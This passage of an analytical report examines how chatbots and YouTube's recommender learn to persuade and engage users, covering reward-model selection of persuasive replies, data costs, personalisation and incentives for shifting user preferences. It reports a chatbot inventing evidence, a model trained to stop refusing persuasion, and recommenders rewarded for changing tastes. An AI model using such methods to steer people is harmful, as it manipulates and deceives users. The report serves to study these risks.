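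The other was a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how far the person's opinion would eventually move. They also trained it to predict whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the person would write next, and how the person would rate the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising quirks of its training data. They then used the reward model to choose among 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment.

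The table shows each version's effect in percentage points, compared with a control group. The researchers couldn't fine-tune the commercial models on the successful conversations.

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | | 8.1 | |
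| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | | 8.9 | |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | | 9.7 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | | 11.8 | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | | 12.7 | |

Across the two Llama models, imitation added 0.26 points, which could be chance, and the reward model added 2.32. With the reward model, the small Llama model was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone without access to a leading model could come close to one this way. The average gain across the commercial models was only 0.63 points.

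With the reward model, the Llama models also made about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, without a clear gain in persuasion.

Imitation may have failed because one person's change of opinion is a poor measure of how persuasive a conversation was. The standard errors in *Levers* imply that final opinions varied by about 16 points even after accounting for starting opinions. Suppose, for illustration, that the conversations differed in persuasiveness by only 2 points. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the most successful quarter of conversations would be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than average. Most of them would be ordinary conversations with people whose opinions happened to change a lot. A reward model is trained on equally noisy data,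 but it also learns from the unsuccessful conversations and can average out the noise over all 56,283.

The gain from choosing among candidate replies is roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx c_n \times r \times s$$

Here $s$ is how much the candidates differ in real persuasiveness, and $r$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and their real effects. The factor $c_n$ depends on the number of candidates, and is about 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20. If the candidates differed by 2 points and the correlation were 0.7, choosing the best of 12 would add about 2.3 points. If they differed by only half a point, it would add about 0.6. (These inputs are chosen to resemble the results and don't come from measurements.)

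This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that commercial models may have gained little because their developers' training makes their replies more alike, leaving less variety for the reward model to select from. A ceiling on persuasion is a less convincing explanation. GPT-3.5 started about as persuasive as the large Llama model but gained nothing, although its estimate is imprecise, while the two most persuasive commercial models gained about a point each in the last experiment. Those gains are also uncertain, because an earlier round with 12 candidates found almost no gain for GPT-4.5.

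The method could probably be made more persuasive. The reward model selected only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not, for example, replace a story with a list of facts. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning, which could have made persuasive replies more common over successive rounds.

Dalmiere and colleagues found the reverse, that imitation helped much more than preference data. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to persuade. Training it next to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 73%. They then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded earlier readers more, but this added almost nothing.

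The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model just trained on conspiracy websites is a weak starting point, so learning to write a proper argument could help it a lot, whereas the *Levers* models could already hold a conversation. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments the model had just imitated. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

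Neither team tested how the gain changes with the amount of data on opinion change. The reward model used 56,283 conversations, but perhaps 10,000 would have been nearly as good, or a million much better.

### Why data on beliefs is expensive

Measuring an effect on opinion takes many people because opinions vary so much. If opinions have a spread of $\sigma$, the gap between two groups of $n$ people has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs $\delta$ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

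$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a spread of 20 points and an effect of 2 points, this gives 1,600 people per group. A developer would need 3,200 people just to learn which of two instructions works better, and four times as many if the effect were half as large.

| Difference to detect | People per group, spread of 20 | People per group, spread of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,600 | about 1,000 |
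| 1 point | 6,400 | about 4,100 |
| 0.43 points | about 35,000 | about 22,000 |

Lasting effects take even more data to detect. If only 40% of a difference remains after a month, detecting it takes about six times as many people as detecting the initial difference, and the researchers have to get them to come back.

This formula applies to a test between two versions. It can't be used to calculate how many conversations a reward model needs, since a reward model can learn about many tactics from the same conversations. But it does show how little each conversation reveals. That may help explain why coaching did so little for the elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' expert study, who each had only about 20 of their own conversations to learn from. With a spread of 16 points, an average over 20 conversations has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a debater would have had trouble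 telling a better technique from luck.

Collecting this data is expensive compared with recording clicks, but a well-funded organisation, such as a national campaign, could afford it. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations come to about 8,400 hours. At an assumed £12 an hour, that would cost about £100,000, not counting the questionnaires or running the models.

Some researchers try to avoid collecting feedback from people by simulating them instead. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade, using 1,800 generated situations. A larger language model plays the listener, and another judges the persuading model's strategy. Unlike Dezfouli and colleagues' simulated player, this listener isn't fitted to recorded human choices.

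A simulated listener may respond to different things than a person does. *DiPS* (2026) tested ways of persuading residents to evacuate, first with simulated residents and then with people playing the residents' roles. The overall rate of agreement was similar, but results for particular methods and characters differed considerably. The paper's own method worked with people but did worse than its competitors in simulation, so a developer who trusted the simulation would have discarded it.

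Another shortcut is to use existing records. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2024) started from 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that the same author had posted around the same time but that received very different numbers of likes. They used these pairs to train a small model to rewrite text more persuasively. The data cost far less than interviews would have, but a like shows that someone approved of a tweet, not that it changed their mind.

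### How engagement grows with data

A company can easily collect enough engagement data to test how much more of it helps. Chai Research published such a test in 2023, using the reward model that chose replies in its app. Each row of training data contained one chatbot reply, part of the conversation before it, and a label showing whether the user kept writing. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on 62,000 to 24 million rows, then compared the chatbot using each one with the same chatbot without a reward model.

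They fitted a straight line to the percentage gain in conversation length:

$$\text{gain} \approx 11.4 \times \log_{10}(\text{rows}) - 50.3$$

The logarithm must be base 10, because the paper describes the slope as the gain from ten times as much data, and a natural logarithm would predict a 75% gain from just 62,000 rows. With base 10, the line predicts about 8% for 125,000 rows, close to the 8.8% the researchers measured in one test.

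| Rows | Gain predicted by the line | With the format change |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 4% | |
| 1 million | 18% | |
| 8 million | 28% | 42% |
| 24 million | 34% | 48% |

The last column is needed because the researchers changed the reward model's input at 8 million rows, from the last three exchanges of a conversation to the last 256 tokens. The gain then jumped by 14 points. The measured gain at 24 million rows was about 50%, but nearly a third of the rise from the smallest dataset to the largest came from this change.

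On the fitted line, doubling the data adds about 3.4 points, however much a company already has. Going from 1 million rows to 2 million is easy, but a company with 24 million rows would need another 24 million for the same gain. The line would reach zero at about 26,000 rows, though the researchers didn't test datasets that small.

Other changes could affect conversation length as much as extra data. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of 4 made conversations about 14% longer but took four times as much computation. Adding a one-second delay to every reply made conversations 3% shorter, so a company that doubled its data but made its chatbot a second slower might gain almost nothing.

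Longer conversations didn't translate directly into more returning users. In a 30-day test with new users, Irvine and colleagues compared reward models that had learned to predict different events:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
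| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would, for example, raise retention from 10% to 13%. Training the system to avoid replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back more users than training on conversation length did. Even when the goal is engagement, the choice of label can matter more than the amount of data.

Approval data was less useful here. Chai asked for a star rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be due to chance. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10%, probably because they learned to avoid bad replies.

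The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because the paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some results. Two reward models, each trained on 12 million rows but with different labels and tested separately, lengthened conversations by 28% and 51%. A modern chatbot might also have less room to improve, as the leading models did in the *Levers* experiments.

No comparable curve seems to be public for a newer chatbot. Meta's account of its AI characters compares successive versions, which doesn't isolate the effect of more data. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares sources of feedback for a video recommender rather than amounts of it. Training directly on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, and using a reward model instead raised it by 0.54%.

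Chai's curve also doesn't show how much data persuasion needs, because nobody measured the users' beliefs. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to persuade, but length alone doesn't make it persuasive. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the slowed-down AI was much less persuasive than the normal one, even though people talked to both for almost the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5).

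### How fast ratings accumulate

Ratings are rarer than records of behaviour, but a popular chatbot can still collect them quickly. Han and colleagues' training set of a million examples contained at most about 100,000 distinct positive reactions. Meta's chatbot received about one Love reaction per 1,000 messages, and at that rate, collecting 100,000 takes 100 million messages.

The time this takes depends on the size of the service:

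| Chatbot messages per day | Time to collect 100,000 reactions |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 days |
| 10 million | 10 days |
| 100 million | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 2.4 hours |

These volumes are illustrative and don't describe particular companies. A service that sent 20 replies a day to each of 5 million people would reach the volume in the third row. A chatbot whose users rated 1% of replies would need a tenth of the time.

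For the largest services, training would take longer than collecting users' reactions. Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days to train one new version of the chatbot. Testing it on users takes more time.

Much of the data would cover subjects of little use to a persuader. Love reactions were most common in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. If 1% came from political discussions, 100,000 reactions would include only 1,000 of them. Those would show which replies people enjoyed, without showing whether the replies changed their minds.

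More ratings can't fix this mismatch. They help a reward model predict ratings more accurately, but in the formula for choosing among replies, the gain in persuasion depends on how closely the model's scores match actual changes of opinion. If approval and persuasiveness were unrelated, even perfect predictions of approval would add nothing. If they were weakly related, a huge supply of ratings might still be useful, especially alongside a smaller set of opinion measurements. The *Levers* reward model combined the two in a limited way, through training on thumbs-up predictions, but *Levers* doesn't report how much that training helped.

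### What data on one person adds

A chatbot could also use information about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on a large scale in the *Levers* experiments. They first gave models a person's starting opinion and the person's explanation of it. In later experiments, they also used nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, when fine-tuning models or choosing among replies.

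Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5. The largest gains, about 0.9 points, came from the Llama models when the reward model could see the personal information. In the last experiment, however, personalisation helped commercial models more without the reward model than with it, which weakens the case from the Llama results that a better method might achieve more.

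Other researchers have reported much larger benefits. In an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without that information. The study's well-known 64.4% success rate appears to express the same result, since raising even odds (1 to 1) by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or a 64.4% chance.

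The 81.2% increase in odds reflects two changes, replacing a human with an AI and adding personal information, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalisation alone. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, as *Levers* did with its models. Dalmiere and colleagues treated the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation when they planned their study, which may be one reason they expected a larger effect from GPT-4 than they found.

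Matz and colleagues (2024) compared personalised with non-personalised messages in four studies with 1,788 participants, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charity. The personalised messages, which ChatGPT wrote, had significantly more influence. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) cites this work as evidence that people *perceive* personalised messages as more persuasive. Such impressions can differ from what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity.

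*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested donation appeals in two studies. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A company that personalises messages using stored details can therefore lose money when those details are wrong. If a correct detail gained £1 and a wrong one cost £2, personalisation would pay only if more than two-thirds of the details were right. An experiment that compared well-matched messages only with mismatched ones would exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because part of the difference would come from the harm done by the mismatch.

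The benefits of personalising messages often seem to be small. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes work by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky in which political ads were slightly more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study that found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from customised messages. Evidence from controlled tests is still limited, since Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used personalisation.

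Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the generic version that personalized messages were compared with. Personalization can improve a bland advert a lot, but a chatbot that can give 25 relevant facts may already include the one that matters to a particular person. The "generic" chatbots in the *Levers* experiments could also respond to what people told them. If someone said they worried about hospital waiting times, the chatbot could talk about waiting times without having seen a profile. The experiments therefore measured the value of knowing about someone in advance, not the full value of adapting to them.

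Detecting a benefit of 0.43 points takes about 22,000 people per group, even with the smaller spread, so most studies would miss it. The smaller studies that report a benefit will tend to be those where it was unusually large, because of the setting or by luck.

None of these experiments gave a chatbot months of someone's conversations, or a record of which arguments had worked on them before. Such a record could be more useful than knowing their age and party, but a chatbot would struggle to build it by trial and error. If one person's reactions varied from day to day as much as reactions vary between people, detecting a 2-point difference between two tactics would take about 2,000 conversations, 1,000 with each tactic. At one conversation a day, that is more than five years. Instead, the chatbot would have to find tactics that work on many people and then recognise who they suit. In Williams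 and colleagues' simulated training, the model did something like this when it singled out 2% of users.

### Purchases as data on action

Someone who wants to change people's behavior may not need to measure their beliefs. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A reward model trained on opinions could therefore give the highest scores to the wrong replies for a fundraiser or a shop.

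Purchases are the most likely source of plentiful data on action, because shops record them anyway. Each one carries little information, since most people don't buy. Suppose 2% of shoppers buy after talking to a chatbot, and a new way of describing products would raise that to 2.2%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so the sample-size formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.002^2} \approx 78{,}000$$

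That is about 49 times as many people per group as the opinion experiment with 1,600, but the shop doesn't have to pay them or ask them anything. With a million shopping conversations a day, it could finish the test in under four hours. If sales rose, it would make money while collecting the data.

Large effects take far fewer people to detect. In the eBook experiment, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to persuade them, compared with 22% of people using ordinary search. The same formula suggests that about 26 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. A shop could find out almost immediately that persuasion works, then use data from its many other purchases to make small improvements.

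Without random assignment, a reward model trained on purchases might learn to favour whatever the chatbot says to people who were about to buy anyway, such as "Shall I add it to your basket?" Shops would also have to subtract returned goods, or the chatbot could be rewarded for selling people things they soon regret buying. This is harder because a return or a cancelled subscription may come weeks after the conversation.

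Jiang and colleagues trained Facebook's ad-writing model on clicks rather than purchases because purchases were rare. A chatbot that handles the whole sale could reduce that problem, since it would record the conversation and the payment together.

It is an open question how much a model trained on sales would learn about persuasion in general. Some sales tactics, such as answering an objection quickly, might also work in a political argument, but others, such as offering a discount or reminding people that stock is low, would be of little use. Sellers also have a record of each purchase, while campaigns can't see how any one person voted because the ballot is secret.

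## How YouTube's recommendation algorithm learns, compared with a chatbot

YouTube has far more data on behaviour than any persuasion experiment. According to YouTube's *How YouTube recommendations work*, its recommendation algorithm learns every day from over 80 billion pieces of information, called signals. These signals record what viewers do and like, not what they come to believe, and the algorithm only chooses among videos that other people have made. A chatbot usually has less data to learn from, but it can write its own messages.

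### From billions of videos to one page

YouTube has about 20 billion videos and adds millions every day, according to Tandon (2025), in *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*. It can't compare them all each time someone opens the app, so it works in steps:

1. Candidate generation narrows the catalogue to a few hundred videos that the person might watch.
2. Ranking gives each candidate a score.
3. The page shows the highest-scoring videos in order.

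*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes an early version of the algorithm, which used one neural network to pick candidate videos and another to rank them. The candidate network predicted which video a person would watch next, using information such as their recent watches and searches, age, gender, region and device. It relied on collaborative filtering, which bases suggestions on the habits of similar people. If many people who watch the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, the system may suggest jazz to you.

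Google trained this network on videos people had finished, not on thumbs-up ratings or surveys, because it had vastly more records of watching. It also took the same number of examples from each user so a small group of very active people wouldn't dominate.

Accurate predictions of behaviour did not always make good recommendations. If someone had just searched for Taylor Swift, the best prediction was that they would next watch something from the search results. But a homepage that repeated those results performed very badly, so the engineers removed the order of people's recent activity from the network's input.

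The ranking network examined only a few hundred videos, so it could use much more information about each one. In 2016 it predicted how long a person would watch a video if YouTube showed it to them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a ranking system with several competing objectives. The system predicted different kinds of behaviour, such as clicking and rating, and combined the predictions into one score. It also had to correct for bias in the data, since a video at the top of a list gets clicks partly because of its position.

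YouTube still uses this basic sequence. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said the system builds a new ranking for each viewer when they open the app. It takes account of their watch history, the time of day and their device, then gathers candidate videos and ranks them.

### Clicks, watch time and satisfaction

In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by overall popularity, and few people watched what it recommended. It then began to personalise its recommendations. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, explains how the company has since changed its measure of success.

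Clicks were an obvious early measure, but a click shows only that a video's title and picture were appealing. Goodrow describes a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube added watch time in 2012 to deal with this, and views immediately fell by 20%.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people can spend hours on videos and regret it. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Since most people never see or answer a survey, the company trains a model to predict everyone's answers, and checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube said it had changed to a "focus on satisfaction" in 2016, and that it also used likes, dislikes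 and shares to measure satisfaction.

The choice of measure can completely change which video ranks first. Suppose YouTube shows each of three videos to 100 people. (The numbers are invented.)

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Share of watch time rated 4 or 5 stars | Total minutes | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "match footage" | 12 | 1 | 20% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Late-night compilation | 5 | 20 | 30% | 100 | 30 |
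| Real match highlights | 6 | 12 | 80% | 72 | 57.6 |

The misleading video wins on clicks, the compilation on watch time and the highlights on valued watch time.

In this report's terms, clicks and watch time measure engagement, while survey answers measure approval. Neither measures whether a video is true. Goodrow points out that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge samples of videos, trains a model to imitate their judgements, and uses that model to demote misinformation. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, because users' approval was a poor guide to whether the chatbot's answers were good.

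YouTube now tells creators that its algorithm has two goals, which are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Beaupré says no single measure is enough, and that the weights vary between people and situations. For example, watch time may be more informative for television viewers, and likes for phone viewers, who can press the button more easily. These statements describe YouTube's intentions, but without the weights an outsider can't tell how much engagement still counts when it conflicts with satisfaction.

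### Rewarding what happens later in the evening

A system trained to predict the next watch isn't trained to favor videos that lead to a long evening of viewing. Reinforcement learning can train it to do so. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train one of YouTube's many candidate generators, as described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. The reward was zero if the viewer didn't click a video; if they did, it also took account of their activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

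The main difficulty was that the system had to learn from recommendations made by earlier versions. Suppose one video is worth 10 points to a viewer and another is worth 1, but the old system showed the better video only 5% of the time. Without a correction, training would lead the new system to recommend each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.05}{10 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

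The new system would therefore show the better video only 34% of the time, because the old system had rarely shown it. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to choices that the new system would make more often than the old one. If the old system chose a video 5% of the time and the new one would choose it 20% of the time, each recorded choice of that video counts four times.

Large weights can let a few lucky results dominate training, so the team capped them at about 20. When it raised the cap to about 150 in a test, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

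The correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old system's favourites but did not clearly change viewing time. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. In another test, Chen and colleagues added some randomness to the recommendations shown to 5% of users. Training on the results raised viewing time by 0.07%. These gains are small in relative terms, but they amount to a lot of viewing on a service with billions of users.

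Google researchers have also tried rewarding behaviour that predicts effects much further ahead. Minmin Chen of Google Research describes a study on a recommendation platform with billions of users, in which researchers found patterns of behaviour linked to more frequent visits five months later and then used these patterns as rewards. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extended the approach of Chen and colleagues to whole sessions.

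Rewarding a recommendation system for later viewing creates an incentive to change what people want. If watching one conspiracy video made someone likely to watch ten more, the first video would earn credit for some of the later viewing. A first guitar lesson that led to more lessons would earn credit in the same way. Training treats the two cases alike unless another part of the system distinguishes them. The incentive can also exist without the system having learned to act on it.

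### Recommenders built on language models

YouTube now also finds candidate videos with a version of Gemini, Google's large language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained to recommend videos.

They first gave each video a short code, which the model could treat like a word. The code reflects the video's content and which other videos people watch alongside it, so two volleyball videos have similar codes. Then they continued the model's training on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples came from viewing histories and half from information about videos, such as titles and transcripts. After this, the model could relate the codes to ordinary language.

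Finally, the engineers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write the code of the next video a person would click. They scored each click for its value to the user and used more of the high-scoring clicks in training. In one version, the model received roughly the person's last 100 watches, including how long ago each was and how much of the video they watched. It then wrote several codes, which YouTube matched to real videos. Fewer than 5% of the codes matched no video.

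The model trains on about 250 million examples a day, while the older YouTube model it was compared with needs several billion. A language model can therefore reduce the behavioural data that a recommender needs, just as it let experimenters produce a persuasive chatbot without any feedback data. The daily total is still ten times the size of Chai's largest dataset for predicting whether users would keep writing, and over 4,000 times the number of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to predict changes of opinion.

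He and his colleagues tested the new model by adding its candidates to YouTube's existing ones. For a fair comparison, other users got the same number of extra candidates from the best older model.

| Change compared with the older model | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Users who engaged | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

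The new model also recommended a wider range of videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of what it showed people was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts. It could therefore match people with more specialised videos, which is useful to a viewer with an unusual hobby but could also help someone find obscure propaganda.

### An evening of watching and an evening of chatting

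YouTube's 80 billion signals a day include watches, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, survey answers and requests not to see a video or channel again. Its guidance for creators says the system also considers which videos people ignore. If about 2 billion people use YouTube each day, as the title of Tandon's talk suggests, that is roughly 40 signals per person per day. The estimate is rough because YouTube gave the same 80 billion figure in 2021 and doesn't explain how it counts signals.

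Suppose someone spends two hours on YouTube and watches eight videos, choosing each from a page of 12. They then spend two hours with a chatbot, which sends 30 replies. Nam and colleagues found that people using a coding assistant rated 0.6% of its replies and expressed a positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns. The table uses those rates, and the other numbers are invented.

| Signal | Watching | Chatting |
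|---|---|---|
| Whether the person responded to what the system showed | 96 (8 clicks, 88 videos passed over) | 30 (29 replies answered, 1 not) |
| Time spent | 8 watch times | 1 conversation length |
| Deliberate ratings | 2 (a like and a "Not interested") | 0.2 on average |
| Other reactions | 1 search | 2.4 expressions of feeling |
| Measured changes of belief | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 107 | about 34 |

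YouTube gets about three times as many signals from an evening of watching as a chatbot gets from an evening of chatting, but 88 of them are videos that the person passed over. These are weak evidence, because the person may not have noticed them. Beaupré described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's new videos, but YouTube's logs showed that it had recommended them 19 times without the viewer noticing. Without the videos passed over, YouTube would get only 19 signals from the evening, fewer than the chatbot.

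YouTube's greater advantage is that it shows the same video to many people. If 100,000 people see a video and 5% click on it, YouTube can estimate the click rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. A chatbot may never send the same long reply twice, so its developer needs a reward model to estimate the effect of each reply from reactions to similar ones.

The chat may still reveal more about the person. Watching eight videos about mortgages suggests an interest in buying a home, but a person can explain in one message that they are getting divorced and are afraid of losing the house.

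### Which system could manipulate people more easily?

A chatbot has more power to manipulate than YouTube's recommendation algorithm because it can write new text. If someone doubts a claim, the chatbot can answer that particular doubt, or invent evidence, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments. YouTube's algorithm can only recommend an existing video that addresses the doubt. However, creators make more of whatever gets recommended, so the algorithm can influence what people make without writing anything itself. YouTube also lets creators test several titles and thumbnails, and keeps whichever gets the most watch time per showing.

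YouTube has dense data on viewers' behaviour, while chatbot ratings are sparse, so YouTube has an advantage in learning what keeps people watching. This helps with manipulation only if the methods that hold someone's attention also change their beliefs or decisions. A chatbot company could reduce the gap by training on behaviour as well as ratings, as Chai did, but it would face the same limitation.

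**How often the system learns.** YouTube has to recommend a new Taylor Swift video within minutes or hours, so it updates its version of Gemini over hours or days. Tandon says the original Gemini's main training happens only about once every three to six months. Frequent updates would let a recommender exploit a new fear or rumour sooner, but would also let the company correct mistakes sooner. The difference is smaller than these schedules suggest, because a chatbot can respond to new information within a conversation without retraining, and Cursor has retrained a language model on users' reactions in about five hours.

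**Knowledge of the user.** YouTube may have years of someone's viewing history, along with their subscriptions and comments. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations and search results*, it may also use activity from elsewhere in their Google account. This makes it better than a chatbot at detecting habits that people wouldn't mention or don't recognise in themselves. A chatbot is more likely to learn people's reasons, which are more useful for constructing an argument. Personal information added very little to persuasion in the *Levers* experiments, so neither advantage should count for much without evidence that the system can use it.

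A slanted recommender may be harder to detect than a slanted chatbot. Each video could be accurate and worth watching while the selection as a whole gave a distorted picture. To notice, the viewer would have to know which videos the system had left out, and a pattern that developed over months wouldn't be visible on any single page. A chatbot's false claim appears in the conversation, where the user can check it, even if most people don't. Users of either system can't see what the company rewarded in training, so both could be cases of hidden influence.

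A YouTube recommendation is also easier to refuse than a chatbot's answer. YouTube offers a page of alternatives, and Beaupré says that even subscribers who see a channel's videos in their feeds click on them 10% of the time or less. A chatbot often gives one answer, and the user may not know what other answers were possible.

People who open YouTube with nothing in mind let it choose the subject, which gives it more power than a chatbot over what they think about. A chatbot usually has to wait for a subject to come up, and basic income rarely did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. But someone who asks a chatbot which loan to take is already paying attention and may be about to act on the answer, which gives the chatbot a considerable advantage in influencing that particular decision.

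Beaupré thinks people exaggerate YouTube's power to set the subject. In his view, YouTube recommends longer videos because people who watch on televisions want them, not because the company is pushing them. That is plausible, but PPC Land notes that YouTube has also changed the layout of its home feed, and that outsiders can't separate the effects of such decisions from what viewers wanted anyway.

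YouTube is better placed to shape habits and attention gradually, while a chatbot is better placed to change a specific belief or choice. How they compare depends heavily on what each company rewards its system for. A chatbot that nobody trains or instructs to persuade could easily have less influence than a recommender trained to increase watch time, even though the chatbot is much better at constructing an argument.

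### Joining conversations to feeds

Meta already combines the two kinds of data by using people's conversations with its AI to help choose what they see in their feeds. If someone tells the chatbot they have taken up hiking, Meta can test that information by showing them a hiking group in their feed and recording whether they join.

This removes part of the trade-off between knowing someone's behaviour and knowing their reasons, and it makes personal disclosures more valuable to Meta. If a chatbot that asked more about people's lives led to better-targeted ads, Meta would have a commercial reason to encourage those questions, even if the conversations themselves earned nothing. Meta's announcement doesn't describe training its chatbot to do this, and its promise to keep sensitive topics out of ad targeting would limit the most obvious abuses in advertising.

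ChatGPT's ads place a recommender inside a chatbot, though OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers. If a chatbot recommended products in its own words and its developer trained it on the resulting sales, the chatbot would have both a recommender's feedback and the ability to argue.

YouTube is experimenting with recommenders that people can talk to. Someone could tell the system that they want to learn Spanish and watch less late-night comedy, and it could explain why it had suggested a video. Viewers could have more control because they could state goals that their past clicks don't show. But if YouTube rewarded the system when its explanations got people to press play, training would favour persuasive explanations, whether or not they gave the real reason for the recommendation.

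Tandon also expects YouTube to recommend personalised versions of videos, and eventually to generate videos for individual viewers, though he says this is some way off. Such a system would not be limited to what creators had already made, but it would lose one of YouTube's main advantages, because a video made for one person can't be tested on 100,000 others first.

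## Whether recommendation algorithms have changed what people believe and do

A recommender rewarded for what people watch later can increase its reward by changing their tastes, but that doesn't show that any recommender has done so. Three claims need separate evidence: that recommendation algorithms change what people watch, that they change what people believe or do, and that they make people easier to predict. The first is well established, since every A/B test in which a new algorithm raises viewing time supports it. The other two are much harder to test because platforms record people's clicks but not their opinions.

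### Russell's argument about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known version of the claim about prediction in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by just showing them items they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making people more extreme would help the algorithm get more clicks. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks for evidence.

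Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might shift individual users' interests, or it might drive away users who are hard to predict, which can raise its score even if nobody has changed their mind.

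A system trained only on the response to its current recommendation isn't rewarded for any later benefit of changing someone, so it normally wouldn't learn to act on this incentive. To test this, Krueger and his co-authors built a tiny game in which a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on immediate reward almost always kept the half point, as intended.

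The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs then often learned to invest in the next round, although the rewards had not changed. Programs trained with one common learning method learned to do this in three of five runs even without the outer layer.

A company does something similar by hand when it A/B tests many versions of its recommender for weeks and keeps the winners. Even if each version only predicts the next click, the company could select versions that happen to change people in ways that make them use the product more later.

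In a simulated news service, the outer layer made users' interests drift faster and further. But Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation by assuming that showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic. Real readers may not respond that way, so the result only shows how training exploits such an effect when it exists.

### How steering can pay

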